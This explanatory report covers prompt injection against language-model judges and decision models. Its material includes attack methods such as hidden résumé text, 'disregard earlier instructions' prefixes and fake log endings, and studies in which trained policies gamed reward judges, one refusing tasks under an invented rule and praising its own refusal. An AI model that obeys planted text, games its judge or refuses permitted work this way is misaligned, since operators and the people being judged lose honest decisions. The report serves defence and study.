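# Prompt injection against language models that judge and decide: why checking the output is not enough, and how to design for it

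## Language models as judges, and what prompt injection is

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Most people know these models as chatbots, but organisations also use them to judge. Recruitment systems such as Greenhouse and Lever apply AI to résumés early in hiring (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, 2026). *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmarking, training other models and AI-assisted review as further uses.

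Prompt injection means placing text in the material a model reads to change what the model does or concludes. The best-known cases involve assistants that leak private data or send messages nobody asked for. When the model is a judge, however, people can't tell from the grade alone whether it was manipulated, because a 7 out of 10 looks the same either way.

### What a judge receives and returns

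A judge is a language model or decision model whose score, label, ranking or choice a person or another system relies on. A decision model is a newer kind of system that returns probabilities over fixed options and writes no free text. A chatbot that gives a user its opinion of a poem is a judge only if somebody acts on that opinion.

Al Masoud and colleagues write a language-model judge as a function, R = P_θ(X_n, C), where X_n is the n items under evaluation, C is the evaluation context, R is the result, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training. The context holds the task instructions and the criteria, often as a rubric that assigns points, and sometimes a few graded examples. Given one item, the judge returns an absolute assessment such as a score or a label. Given two, it picks the better one, and given more, it ranks them. It may also give a written rationale. The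 parameters do not change while the judge works, so the model has to infer how to grade from the context alone. The operator therefore turns a general-purpose model into an essay grader rather than a translator entirely through text supplied at the time of use.

Suppose that a college asks applicants for a short essay on whether the town should close its high street to cars. The rubric offers up to 4 points for argument, up to 4 for evidence and up to 2 for language, and an applicant needs 6 of the 10 points to get in. A program pastes each essay below the instructions and the rubric, sends the whole to a language model, picks the points out of the reply, adds them up and writes "admit" or "reject" in the applicant's file. One applicant argues clearly but offers hardly any evidence. The judge awards 3, 1 and 1, which makes 5 points and a rejection. (The college could also have asked which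 of two essays is better, or for a ranking of all of them, or for a bare label such as "ready" or "not ready".)

The essay in this example is submitted text, meaning text that the judge must read but whose author the operator has no reason to trust. The decision pipeline is the whole chain from the essay through the judge to the entry in the file.

### Why the rubric and the essay reach the model as one text

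The formula separates the essay (X) from the rubric (C), but the running system normally joins them into one text before the model processes them. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model then uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, adds one to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes all tokens as inputs to the same learned function. A sentence about awarding points therefore goes through the same computation whether the college wrote it in the rubric or an applicant wrote it in the essay.

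Database software once had a similar flaw. Programs would build commands in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed as a name, so a visitor who typed a command instead could make the database carry it out. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's data separate from the command so that the database can never interpret the data as an instruction. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be, because a language model does not distinguish between data and instructions and only predicts the next token.

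Chat systems label the operator's instructions and the user's text with special tokens, and the college can put delimiters around the essay and add a warning not to follow anything inside them. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that neither such markers nor a token's position establishes for certain who wrote the token. A model can learn that the first few hundred tokens usually come from the operator, but this remains a guess. An author can imitate the markers because they belong to the same vocabulary as the rest of the text. Filtering exact copies of them out of the essay would help only partly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* also lists imitated system prompts and carefully chosen phrasing as ways to cross the boundary between instructions and data. If the model decides from content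 alone what is a command and what is data, whoever supplies content can influence that decision.

The argument applies only where trusted and untrusted text arrive in a single stream of tokens and no trusted component outside the model verifies where each piece came from. It would not apply to an architecture that tagged every token with its origin, provided no author could write or alter the tags. Early designs of this kind exist. The argument establishes that a model trained to keep the rubric and the essay apart can fail, but only measurement can show how often a given model does. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful engineering but not as a hard security boundary, which seems the right practical view.

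### From direct to indirect injection

In September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, abandoned a translation task and followed instructions in the text it was supposed to translate. It did so even when the prompt included a warning that the text might contain such instructions. The next day the programmer Simon Willison proposed calling this prompt injection. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, traced the weakness to developers joining a fixed prompt and a user's input into one string, and compared it to SQL injection. He wished for an interface with separate slots for instructions and data. Readers pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with two such slots and that injection still worked through the data slot. By April 2023 Willison had added that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible,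 on the current architecture.

Two months after Goodside's examples, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) published a systematic study, *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They distinguished goal hijacking, in which the attacker makes the model print a chosen text instead of doing its task, from prompt leaking, in which the attacker extracts the application's hidden instructions. They tried short handwritten attacks on 35 application prompts taken from OpenAI's examples page. Goal hijacking succeeded more than half the time against the strongest GPT-3 version they tested, and the weaker versions were harder to hijack. They concluded that an attacker needed ill intent and some trial and error, but hardly any skill. Those models have long since been replaced, but the vocabulary has lasted. So has an assumption shared by most early work, that the attacker is the user and types the attack straight into the application,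 which is called direct injection.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, dropped that assumption. By early 2023 companies were connecting models to search engines, email and documents, so a model might read text that neither its operator nor its user had written. An attacker could leave instructions on a web page, in an email or in a code repository and wait for somebody else's model to fetch them. Greshake and colleagues called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's chat system, on code-completion tools and on test applications of their own. In one case, text on a web page that was invisible to the visitor influenced the assistant in the browser's sidebar. The user in these cases is innocent and may well be the victim.

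Prompt injection against judges is indirect. The applicant in the example uses the college's upload form but never converses with the model; the college does, and its model reads the essay while carrying out the college's request. Kai Greshake soon demonstrated a similar attack. Hackaday's *Get that dream job with a bit of text injection* (2023) reported that he had added text to a PDF of a CV so that an AI screener would see the perfect candidate, and compared the method to an old trick from disreputable search-engine marketing. The added text changed the screener's assessment of the candidate but did not make it leak or send anything, or stop screening.

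### Corrupted judgements, planted instructions and planted claims

That case shows the difference between hijacking an action and corrupting a judgement. Most of the threats in the taxonomy of Greshake and colleagues are hijacked actions or lead to them, such as stealing a user's data or emailing the injected text to further victims. If an injected essay made the college's grader email the other applicants' files to a stranger, the action would lie outside the grader's task, and the college could prevent it by giving the grader no access to email. The taxonomy also includes manipulated content, where the model gives a wrong summary of a document or hides certain sources from the user. Here the model does its assigned job, but does it badly and to someone else's advantage. The college cannot forbid its grader to give 7 points, since some essays deserve 7.

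This limits what an output check can find. An output check tests only what the judge returns, such as its score, stated reasons or proposed action. The college might check that each part of the grade is within the rubric's maximum and that the parts add up to the total. Suppose the weak essay now contains a planted sentence and the judge awards 3, 3 and 1, for a total of 7. The grade passes both checks, and the applicant gets in.

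The sentence that produced the extra points could be a planted instruction or a planted claim. A planted instruction tells the judge what to do, such as to give full marks for evidence. A planted claim asserts something meant to sway the verdict, such as that two examiners have already rated the essay as outstanding. Zhang and colleagues, who examined nearly 200,000 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ, make roughly the same distinction between "instruction injection" and "data injection". They found that data injection was far more common, and their examples of it include hidden lists of skills and invented work experience.

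Planted claims do not fit well into the usual definition of prompt injection, on which the attacker gets the model to carry out a different task from the intended one. A grader misled by the remark about the two examiners is still grading. The border between planted claims and ordinary lying is blurred, since an invented statistic in the body of the essay would mislead a human reader too. But a list of skills in white letters on a white page is hidden from human readers, and its only function is to change what a machine concludes. The wider definition, which covers what a model concludes as well as what it does, includes both planted instructions and planted claims. It is more useful to anyone who builds a judge, because the two need different defences. A model that never obeyed instructions in submitted text would be safe from planted instructions, but it would still have to give the claims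 in an essay some weight in order to grade it.

### When the person under judgement writes the input

An attacker who plants text on a web page has to hope that a model will retrieve it, and may need search-engine tricks to improve the odds. An applicant can rely on the pipeline to deliver the essay to the judge, and the college cannot leave out the untrusted text because that is what it wants judged. The applicant also has an obvious motive and needs very little knowledge. In the threat model of Zhang and colleagues, the job applicant controls every detail of the file, including text that a person will not see, but has only a general awareness that employers screen by machine and knows nothing about the screening system's prompts or design.

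Injection against a judge is also less likely to be discovered. A user whose assistant has sent strange emails may notice and complain. When an applicant uses injection to gain two points, the person who knows about it is the applicant, who benefits. The harm falls on the college and, if places are limited, on another applicant who has no way of finding out. Submitted text may not even have a human author. When developers train one model to score well with another, the first may learn phrases that raise the judge's scores.

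### Decision models

Until September 2026, nearly all work on this problem assumed a judge that writes text. That month the company TypeSafe released Jev, the first of what it calls System One models, after Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. Its founder, Almeida (2026), explains in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that the developer defines the possible answers in advance and the model returns a probability for each instead of generating text. He lists scoring and judging among its uses. Kumari (2026) describes three types of question in *What is Jev?*: a choice among options, a score, or a yes/no probability. The college could ask whether an essay merits admission, receive a probability of 0.4, and have its own code decide what to do with it. Other companies soon released models with the same interface, and Subramanian (2026) compared 14 of them as judges in *To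 Jev or Not to Jev*. Fixed options rule out a stray email or an invented quotation, but the model can still choose the wrong option. Soon after the launch, Tom's Hardware noted in *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* that Jev can still misclassify its input or fall victim to adversarial attacks. When Subramanian appended a note addressed to the evaluator to the worse of two answers, some decision models hardly changed their verdicts, while others reversed a large share of their correct ones.

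## Tracing how submitted text can change a decision

### Mapping the decision pipeline

To find out how an essay could change an admission decision, an auditor can follow its text from the upload form to the entry in the applicant's file. The resulting map should list each place where untrusted text comes in, each model that reads it, each value that one step passes to the next, and each decision that depends on that value. Suppose that the college has added a second language model, which turns the judge's written reasons into a feedback letter. The map might then look like this:

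| Step | Untrusted text coming in | Model that reads it | Value passed on | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | The uploaded file, including hidden text, file name and document properties | None | The essay as plain text | Everything the judge reads |
| Grading | The extracted text | The judge | Three part scores and written reasons | The total and the letter |
| Scoring | The judge's reply, which may quote the essay | None | A total out of 10 | Admission at 6 points or more |
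| Feedback | The judge's reasons | The letter-writing model | A draft letter | Whether the applicant appeals |

Text extraction and scoring involve no language model, but the essay can affect the result at either step. The extraction program may pick up hidden text along with the visible essay. Scoring, which Al Masoud and colleagues call output post-processing, can include extracting numbers, normalising labels, combining several runs and calibrating the result. If the judge quotes a sentence from the essay that mentions a score, a poorly written program may record that score as the grade.

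Untrusted text remains untrusted after a model processes it. The judge's reasons may repeat or paraphrase the essay, so the letter-writing model receives untrusted text even though it never receives the essay itself. A total between 0 and 10 can still be wrong, but it cannot carry a planted sentence to the next model. The letter does not affect the admission decision, so a manipulated letter may embarrass the college but cannot get anyone admitted.

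### Three common shapes

The college's grader produces a score and compares it with a threshold. Automated paper review can work the same way, with the decision depending on a rating. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) measured how planted instructions affected ratings and acceptance rates. Most of the models it tested shifted clearly in the intended direction, while a few, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, hardly reacted. The written summaries barely changed, so an editor who read only those would have had little reason to suspect the ratings.

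Other pipelines rank the submissions and shortlist the best, so the cut-off depends on the other candidates. If planted text added 3 points to every score, neither the order nor the shortlist would change, whereas more people would pass under a fixed pass mark. If only one candidate gains 3 points and moves from eleventh to tenth place, that candidate joins a shortlist of ten and another drops out. The map should also record whether the judge reads candidates separately or together. When it reads them together, one candidate's text can affect how the judge reads another's. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, describe answers that invented extra requirements for the task and then met them. When GPT-4.1 compared two answers side by side, it tended to treat these requirements as the user's own, which put the honest answer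 at a disadvantage.

In a third kind of pipeline, one model summarises the material and a second decides from the summary. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) studied the summarising step in security operations, where language models read computer logs that an intruder can partly write. One attack imitated the end of the log and added a reassuring verdict. With only simple defences, the summaries never contained an explicit "benign" label, but 96% of them left out the intrusion, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. A second model that received only such a summary could dismiss the alarm without making any error in its own reasoning.

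Summaries lose information even when nobody attacks them. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) examined pipelines in which each stage sees only the previous stage's output, and found that accuracy fell by up to 40 percentage points at these handoffs. It also tested giving later stages the original problem again. In a judging pipeline, a second model given the original submission could notice what the summary left out, but it would also read the planted text directly.

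### Defining influence

An auditor who has found a path from the essay to the decision still needs to measure how much the planted text changes. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, describe an attack as a change from

p(a | s, A) to p(a | s′, A).

Here A is the set of options, a is one of them, s is everything the model reads in the clean case, and s′ is the same material with the planted text in it. The influence on option a is its probability given s′ minus its probability given s. If the college's decision model gives "admit" a probability of 0.40 for the clean essay and 0.46 for the manipulated one, the influence is 0.06. The decision stays the same if the college's admission threshold is 0.50, but changes if it is 0.45.

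The options have to stay the same for both measurements because their probabilities always add up to one. If the college added "refer to an examiner" between the two, the probability of "admit" would probably change without any manipulation. For the same reason, the rubric and the wording and order of the options should be identical. A judge that writes text does not usually return such probabilities, but the college can have it grade each version several times and compare how often it reaches each verdict, or compare the average scores.

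### Why small shifts matter near a threshold

Whether an influence changes a decision depends on the decision margin, which is how far the case is from the point where the decision would change. Suppose a judge's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark is 70. The pass mark is half a standard deviation above the mean, so 30.9% of cases pass. If planted text adds 3 points to every score, the mean rises to 68, the pass mark is only 0.2 standard deviations above it, and 42.1% pass. The verdict changes in the 11.2% of cases that would have scored between 67 and 70 without the planted text.

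More generally, if planted text raises scores by δ points and the pass mark is t, the share of all cases that flip is F(t) − F(t − δ), where F(x) is the share of clean scores below x. For small shifts, this is roughly δ times the density of scores just below the pass mark. The same 3 points would flip only 0.8% of cases if the pass mark were 90, because few scores lie near 90. An auditor needs to know both how far planted text moves the score and how many cases lie close to the pass mark.

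The average shift alone also doesn't determine how many verdicts flip. Suppose planted text adds 30 points to a random tenth of the scores and nothing to the rest. The average shift is again 3 points, but 6.9% of verdicts flip instead of 11.2%. If only one applicant in twenty uses planted text and each gains 3 points, about 0.6% of all verdicts flip and the overall mean rises by 0.15 points, a rise that a college would hardly notice in its yearly statistics.

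### What the Decision Hijacking study found

Wu and Lim measured both influence and changed decisions in TypeSafe's Jev. They used the part of InjecAgent, a public set of attacks on assistants that use tools, in which the attacker wants to cause direct harm rather than steal data. Its 510 cases pair each of 30 attacker goals with each of 17 user tasks. In each case Jev read the user's request, the actions taken so far and the latest tool result. It then chose whether to give the final answer, call the user's tool again, or call the tool the attacker wanted. The attacker could change only one part of the tool result. When that part held harmless filler, Jev never chose the attacker's tool.

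The original planted instructions raised the mean probability of the attacker's target by 0.043, and Jev selected it in 9 of the 510 cases, or 1.8%. Jev's choice changed in 3.3% of cases, including changes to actions the attacker had not asked for. In a repeated run, the probability of the safe action fell by 0.084, about twice as much as the target gained, and the rest went to calling the user's tool again. An auditor who tracked only the attacker's target would have missed about half of this shift in probability. Offering Jev eight options instead of three made little difference. The target's probability rose by 0.038, and Jev selected it in 1.6% of cases.

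Adding a prefix that told the model to disregard earlier instructions reduced the rise in probability to 0.009 and the number of successes to zero, although such a prefix strengthens these attacks against some language-model agents. Wu and Lim also tried introducing the planted text as directly related to the task. This raised the target's probability by 0.003 compared with a neutral introduction, far below the 0.02 they had set in advance as the smallest effect of practical interest.

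Their last experiment gave the attacker access to Jev's probabilities. For each case, a program tried 24 variations of the attack, drawn from 72 combinations of openings, endings and repetitions, and kept a variation if it raised the target's probability by at least 0.01. The mean of the highest probabilities rose from 0.043 to 0.084, with most of the gain in the first eight attempts. Because this kind of search also keeps variations that scored well by chance, Wu and Lim ran each selected text five more times and counted a success only if Jev chose the target at least three times. By this stricter test, successes rose from 9 to 18, or from 1.8% to 3.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the final figure runs from 0 to 10% because the successes are clustered. Fourteen of the 18 involved the same attacker goal, an emergency dispatch, and the other four involved the same user task.

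Wu and Lim then examined which cases the attacks had succeeded in. They defined the margin as the probability of the safe action minus the probability of the attacker's target, and also separated cases by how much of the tool result the attacker controlled. The table gives the number of successful attacks after the search.

| Margin before the search | Planted text inside a larger tool result | Planted text as most of the tool result |
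|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 12 of 12 | 1 of 1 |
| More than 0.1 | 1 of 468 | 4 of 29 |

The top row overstates how well a small margin predicts a successful attack. Wu and Lim measured the margin with the original attack already in place, and in nine of the 18 cases that ended in success, that attack had worked before the search began. The small margins therefore partly reflect attacks that had already succeeded. An operator who wants to predict which cases are vulnerable should measure the margin on clean text. The bottom row, where the safe action had a comfortable lead, is more informative. The search almost always failed when the planted text sat inside a larger document, but it succeeded in about one case in seven when the attacker had written most of the document, including one case with a margin of 0.47. Wu and Lim present both patterns as exploratory because they looked for them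 after the experiment and found them in a handful of related cases.

The 1.8% figure is not a reliable estimate for an essay grader. The right action was usually obvious in these cases, since somebody who asks an assistant to read a message rarely wants it to call an emergency service. An essay that deserves between 5 and 6 points necessarily has a small margin. The applicant also writes the whole essay, so the college's situation is closer to the right-hand column of the table. Wu and Lim tested only one version of Jev, recorded its choice without carrying out the action, and did not compare it with judges that write text.

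### Legal options can still be the wrong options

Jev never returned an action outside the list, but it sometimes chose the attacker's target, which was on the list. Wu and Lim conclude that type safety, the guarantee that an output has a permitted form, is a different property from resistance to prompt injection.

The same holds for judges that write text. When the security tool in *Poisoning the Watchtower* had to choose from fixed templates instead of writing freely, the success rate of the attack on summaries fell from 96% to 38%. The planted text could still steer the model towards a reassuring template.

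A designer can remove options that no honest case requires. For example, an assistant that only sorts messages doesn't need the ability to delete them. Removing options only partly protects a judge, because a judge needs at least two possible verdicts and the author of the submitted text usually wants one of them.

### When verdicts become training rewards

A judge's errors spread beyond single cases when developers use its verdicts to train another model. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to each question. The judge marks them, and the training program adjusts the policy to produce more answers like the rewarded ones. The pipeline map therefore contains a loop, because the judge's verdicts change the policy's parameters and the changed policy writes the next batch of submitted text.

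Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. Their judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared each answer with a reference solution and replied yes or no. During the run, the answers from the model being trained shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On new questions after training, 94% of its outputs were the same short phrase announcing a line of thought, with no reasoning or answer after it. The judge marked about 90% of these outputs as correct.

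Zhao and colleagues then gave other judges ten near-empty answers, including single punctuation marks, a blank space and stock openings in several languages. Averaged over five sets of questions, the acceptance rate was 14.6% for GPT-4o, 6.0% for OpenAI's o1, 12.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 80.6% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Most of these answers contained no instruction or claim about their own quality, so a filter for planted instructions would have found nothing in them. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five votes helped some models and made others worse.

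### Random errors and errors that a model can learn to trigger

Whether such errors ruin a training run depends mainly on what kind of errors they are. Suppose that a judge accepts wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and rejects right ones with probability ρ⁻. If it errs at random, the expected reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this case mathematically and finds that errors mainly slow learning while J is positive, but that training favours wrong answers when J is negative. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and found broad support for this, but added that random errors can also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed. In one experiment they discuss, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, making J only 0.2, and the model still scored 72% on a mathematics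 test, against 76% with correct rewards.

The result is very different when a feature of the answer triggers the error, because the policy can learn to produce that feature. In another experiment in the review, researchers built a checker that accepted any answer containing a certain word, and the policy's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the difference by writing a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Noise tends to cancel out over many answers because it favours no one kind, but bias rewards the same feature every time, so training keeps pushing the policy towards it.

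A judge can have many such weaknesses, and a policy will not find all of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked whether developers can predict which one it will exploit first. For each pattern of empty answer, they multiplied the rate at which the policy produced it by the rate at which the judge accepted it. If a policy writes 256 answers per training step, 4% of them follow a pattern and the judge accepts 60% of those, the policy is rewarded for that pattern about six times per step. In all 12 of their main runs in which the policy exploited a weakness, it began with the pattern that had the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first pattern in only 6 of the 12.

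Models exploited the judge only on hard questions. The training method compares each answer with others to the same question, so an empty answer that the judge accepts stands out more when most honest attempts fail. To see these effects in a small model, Lyu and colleagues had to add the patterns to its earlier training data because it hardly ever produced them by itself. They also found that newer judges are not necessarily safer. A Qwen model released in 2026 accepted a lone opening bracket as the correct answer to 85% of the questions, while another from the same year accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5%.

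### Policies that learn to inject

The policy can also discover prompt injection in the ordinary sense. Liu and colleagues trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, and used them to train policies on open-ended tasks such as writing. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the policies learned to get high scores from them, while the stronger judge rated the policies lower and lower. Having the small judges reason before scoring seemed to solve the problem, because the stronger judge also rated the resulting policies highly.

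Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs of one such policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B. In every one, the policy refused the task, marked the end of its answer, and then added a favourable assessment of its own refusal and an invented rule that forbade the task. Nobody had written these claims for it. The judges' prompt already contained rules against manipulation, and gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect this pattern after further changes aimed at it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's outputs to the baseline model's about 90% of the time.

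Rubrics do not remove the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models check each criterion that the training judge newly credited. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Often the answer met only part of the criterion or merely touched on its topic. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Even then, models judging without a rubric preferred the answers from before training, partly because the rubrics rewarded completeness and did little to penalise errors or padding.

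Several repairs have partly worked. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences without answers, all labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data. The judge then accepted almost none of their near-empty answers. Gupta and Joshi point out that this test was outside reinforcement learning, and that only seven of the studies they reviewed tested a defence against such errors during training. One of the seven retrained a judge on the strings that had fooled it. This prevented the earlier collapses, but a new search found strings that the repaired judges still accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

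*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the policy cannot rely on any one criterion. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. It narrowed the gap between the training judge and a stronger judge, and raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. But the stronger judge is also a language model, and Liu and colleagues' policy fooled a stronger judge too, so developers should have people read a sample of the outputs before relying on the results.

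## Estimating how often manipulation is attempted, and in what form

A college that wants to protect its essay grader needs some idea of how many applicants will try to manipulate it. Estimating this requires a large set of real submissions, a method for finding planted text in them, and a check on how often that method errs. Zhang and colleagues had all three for résumés. Laboratory experiments cannot provide an estimate because the researchers plant the text themselves, and news reports cannot because they leave out honest submissions and attempts that nobody noticed.

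### Nearly 200,000 résumés

Zhang and colleagues worked with two datasets from hireEZ. One holds 83,277 résumés from the company's applicant-matching product, received between July 2024 and November 2025. The other holds 113,405 résumés from several applicant tracking systems, the software in which employers store and sort applications, and covers July 2019 to December 2025. Their detector flagged 2,030 of the 196,682 résumés, or about 1%, with 993 in the matching dataset (1.19%) and 1,037 in the tracking dataset (0.91%).

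The count covers only hidden text. An applicant can hide text by matching its colour to the background, shrinking it to one point or less, placing it outside the page or behind another object, or putting it in a PDF layer that viewers do not display. The count excludes applicants who address the model or invent a degree in the visible text of the résumé.

### Comparing the page with the extracted text

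A PDF stores characters with instructions for drawing them, and extraction software collects the characters even when a reader can't see them. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that look for differences between the visible page and the extracted text.

The Hybrid Cascade Detector first applies four rules to each piece of text. The first flags type smaller than about 4 points. The second flags text in nearly the same colour as its background, meaning that the distance between the two colours is less than 15 when red, green and blue are each measured from 0 to 255. Pale grey letters with a value of 247 on all three scales, for example, are about 14 away from white. The other two rules use an image of the text to flag areas where the brightness hardly varies and areas where less than 1.5% of the pixels differ from the background. About 2% of résumés trigger one of these rules. GPT-5 then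 reads only the flagged excerpts and classifies each as attempted manipulation or an accident.

The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer gives GPT-5 images of all the pages and the complete extracted text, with instructions to identify passages a human reader would not see and judge whether somebody seems to have hidden them on purpose. This can catch ways of hiding text that the fixed rules miss, but in long documents the model may overlook passages or flag plainly visible sentences as hidden. It also takes about 25 seconds and 1.3 cents per résumé, compared with 1.35 seconds and 0.01 cents for the cascade. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the cascade for the full count, which cost about $20 in total. hireEZ now runs both detectors in its own systems.

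### Checking the detectors by hand

Zhang and colleagues ran both detectors on the matching dataset to find out how often the detectors were right. The analyzer timed out on many files, mainly unusually long ones, which left 62,029 résumés with a result from each detector. The researchers then examined résumés from every combination of results. They confirmed a case only if the text was where the detector had located it, a reader could hardly see it, and its content suggested that it was intended to influence automated screening.

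| Result | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the cascade flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the analyzer flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

A detector's precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The cascade flagged 517 + 276 = 793 résumés. If all of the 517 and 60% of the 276 are correct, about 683 of its alarms were correct, a precision of 86.1%. The same calculation for the analyzer gives 558 correct alarms out of 602, or 92.7%. Most of the cascade's false alarms came from decorative text, watermark fragments left by conversion software, and oddly formatted headers and footers.

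The sample of 100 in the bottom row is too small to establish that missed cases are rare, though Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that they are. If 3% of the unflagged résumés had contained hidden injections, a random sample of 100 would have contained none about one time in twenty. Three per cent of 61,151 is about 1,800 résumés, more than twice as many as the two detectors found combined.

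They also call their overall figure a conservative lower bound, but the 2,030 flagged résumés include false alarms. If the cascade's precision of 86.1% also holds on the tracking dataset, about 1,750 are true detections, or 0.9% of all the résumés. The researchers did not check the precision on that dataset by hand. "About 1%" is a fair description of the hidden text this method can find, though the hand checks do not rule out a true rate of around 4%.

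### A rise in 2024, then a decline

In the tracking dataset, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching dataset, which starts in mid-2024, the share fell from around 1.5% to around 1.0%. The paper's abstract mentions only the increase. The estimated number of manipulated résumés in the matching product still kept growing, because the total number of résumés grew faster than the rate fell. An employer that has to investigate each case would therefore have had more work in 2025.

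Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise, and that applicants became more cautious once employers started looking for hidden text, but they did not test either explanation. Some applicants were already hiding text in 2019, before employers commonly screened with language models. These applicants mostly hid skills and work experience, which could influence a simple keyword search. Zhang and colleagues count such cases as prompt injection because the text was relevant to hiring and somebody had concealed it. This earlier practice could account for more than half of the 2024 rate. The rest, roughly half a percentage point, had disappeared from the tracking dataset by late 2025.

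### Nine in ten cases are planted claims

A language model sorted the flagged text by type. Planted claims made up 90.5% of cases in the matching dataset and 95.7% in the tracking dataset. The most common planted claims were lists of skills. Other applicants hid certificates in the file or copied the employer's job requirements into it. Copying the requirements practically guarantees a match with the employer's search.

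Planted instructions accounted for the other 9.5% and 4.3%, about 140 résumés altogether, or one in 1,400. Roughly 60% of these combined several techniques, such as telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and then supplying a favourable verdict. Another 28% simply asked for the job. All the instructions were readable sentences. Zhang and colleagues found none of the odd-looking strings that researchers produce when they optimise an attack against a particular model, but warn that such attacks could get past detectors designed for simpler ones. The share of instructions was higher in the matching dataset, whose résumés are more recent on average. This may mean that planted instructions are becoming more common, but the two datasets also draw on different groups of applicants.

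One possible reason applicants prefer claims to instructions is that screening software often sorts a résumé into fields such as skills and education before comparing it with the job requirements, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A demand to be hired fits none of these fields and may be dropped, while a hidden skill goes into the skills field. A planted claim can also work on many kinds of screening system, whereas a planted instruction works only on a model that follows it. But applicants may not have reasoned this way, since the old habit of stuffing a résumé with keywords would produce the same pattern.

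The practice occurs across professions and levels of experience. In the matching dataset, the rate was 1.26% among people with a master's degree, 1.07% among people with a bachelor's degree, and about 0.8% among people with more than 20 years of experience. Technology had the most cases because it had the most applicants. These differences are too small to help an employer decide whose résumé to check, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using them to prejudge anyone.

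### Why text-only detectors miss planted claims

An operator might buy a general-purpose detector to avoid comparing pages with extracted text. Zhang and colleagues tested three on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden injections. PromptGuard is a classifier trained on a large collection of attacks. PromptArmor asks a reasoning model whether the text contains an injection. DataSentinel uses a model deliberately made sensitive to injected instructions. The false alarms in the table are calculated from the precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report. Recall is the share of manipulated résumés that a detector finds.

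| Detector | Found, of 100 manipulated résumés | False alarms, among 9,900 others |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 6 |
| DataSentinel | 87 | about 9,600 |

DataSentinel's 87 correct alarms made up 0.9% of all its alarms, so it flagged about 87 ÷ 0.009 ≈ 9,670 résumés, of which about 9,580 were honest. Zhang and colleagues rounded the precision, so the exact number could differ by a few hundred. Flagging every résumé would have given a slightly better precision of 1%. DataSentinel flagged about 97% of the honest résumés but only 87% of the manipulated ones, so a résumé it flagged was slightly less likely to be manipulated than one picked at random.

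Few detectors are this poor, but rare manipulation makes false alarms a problem even for good ones. Suppose a share π of submissions is manipulated, and a detector finds a share r of these while wrongly flagging a share f of the honest ones. Its precision is then

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

With π at 1%, if a detector found every manipulated résumé and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about half of its alarms would be false. The cascade reached its 86.1% because it wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of unmanipulated résumés.

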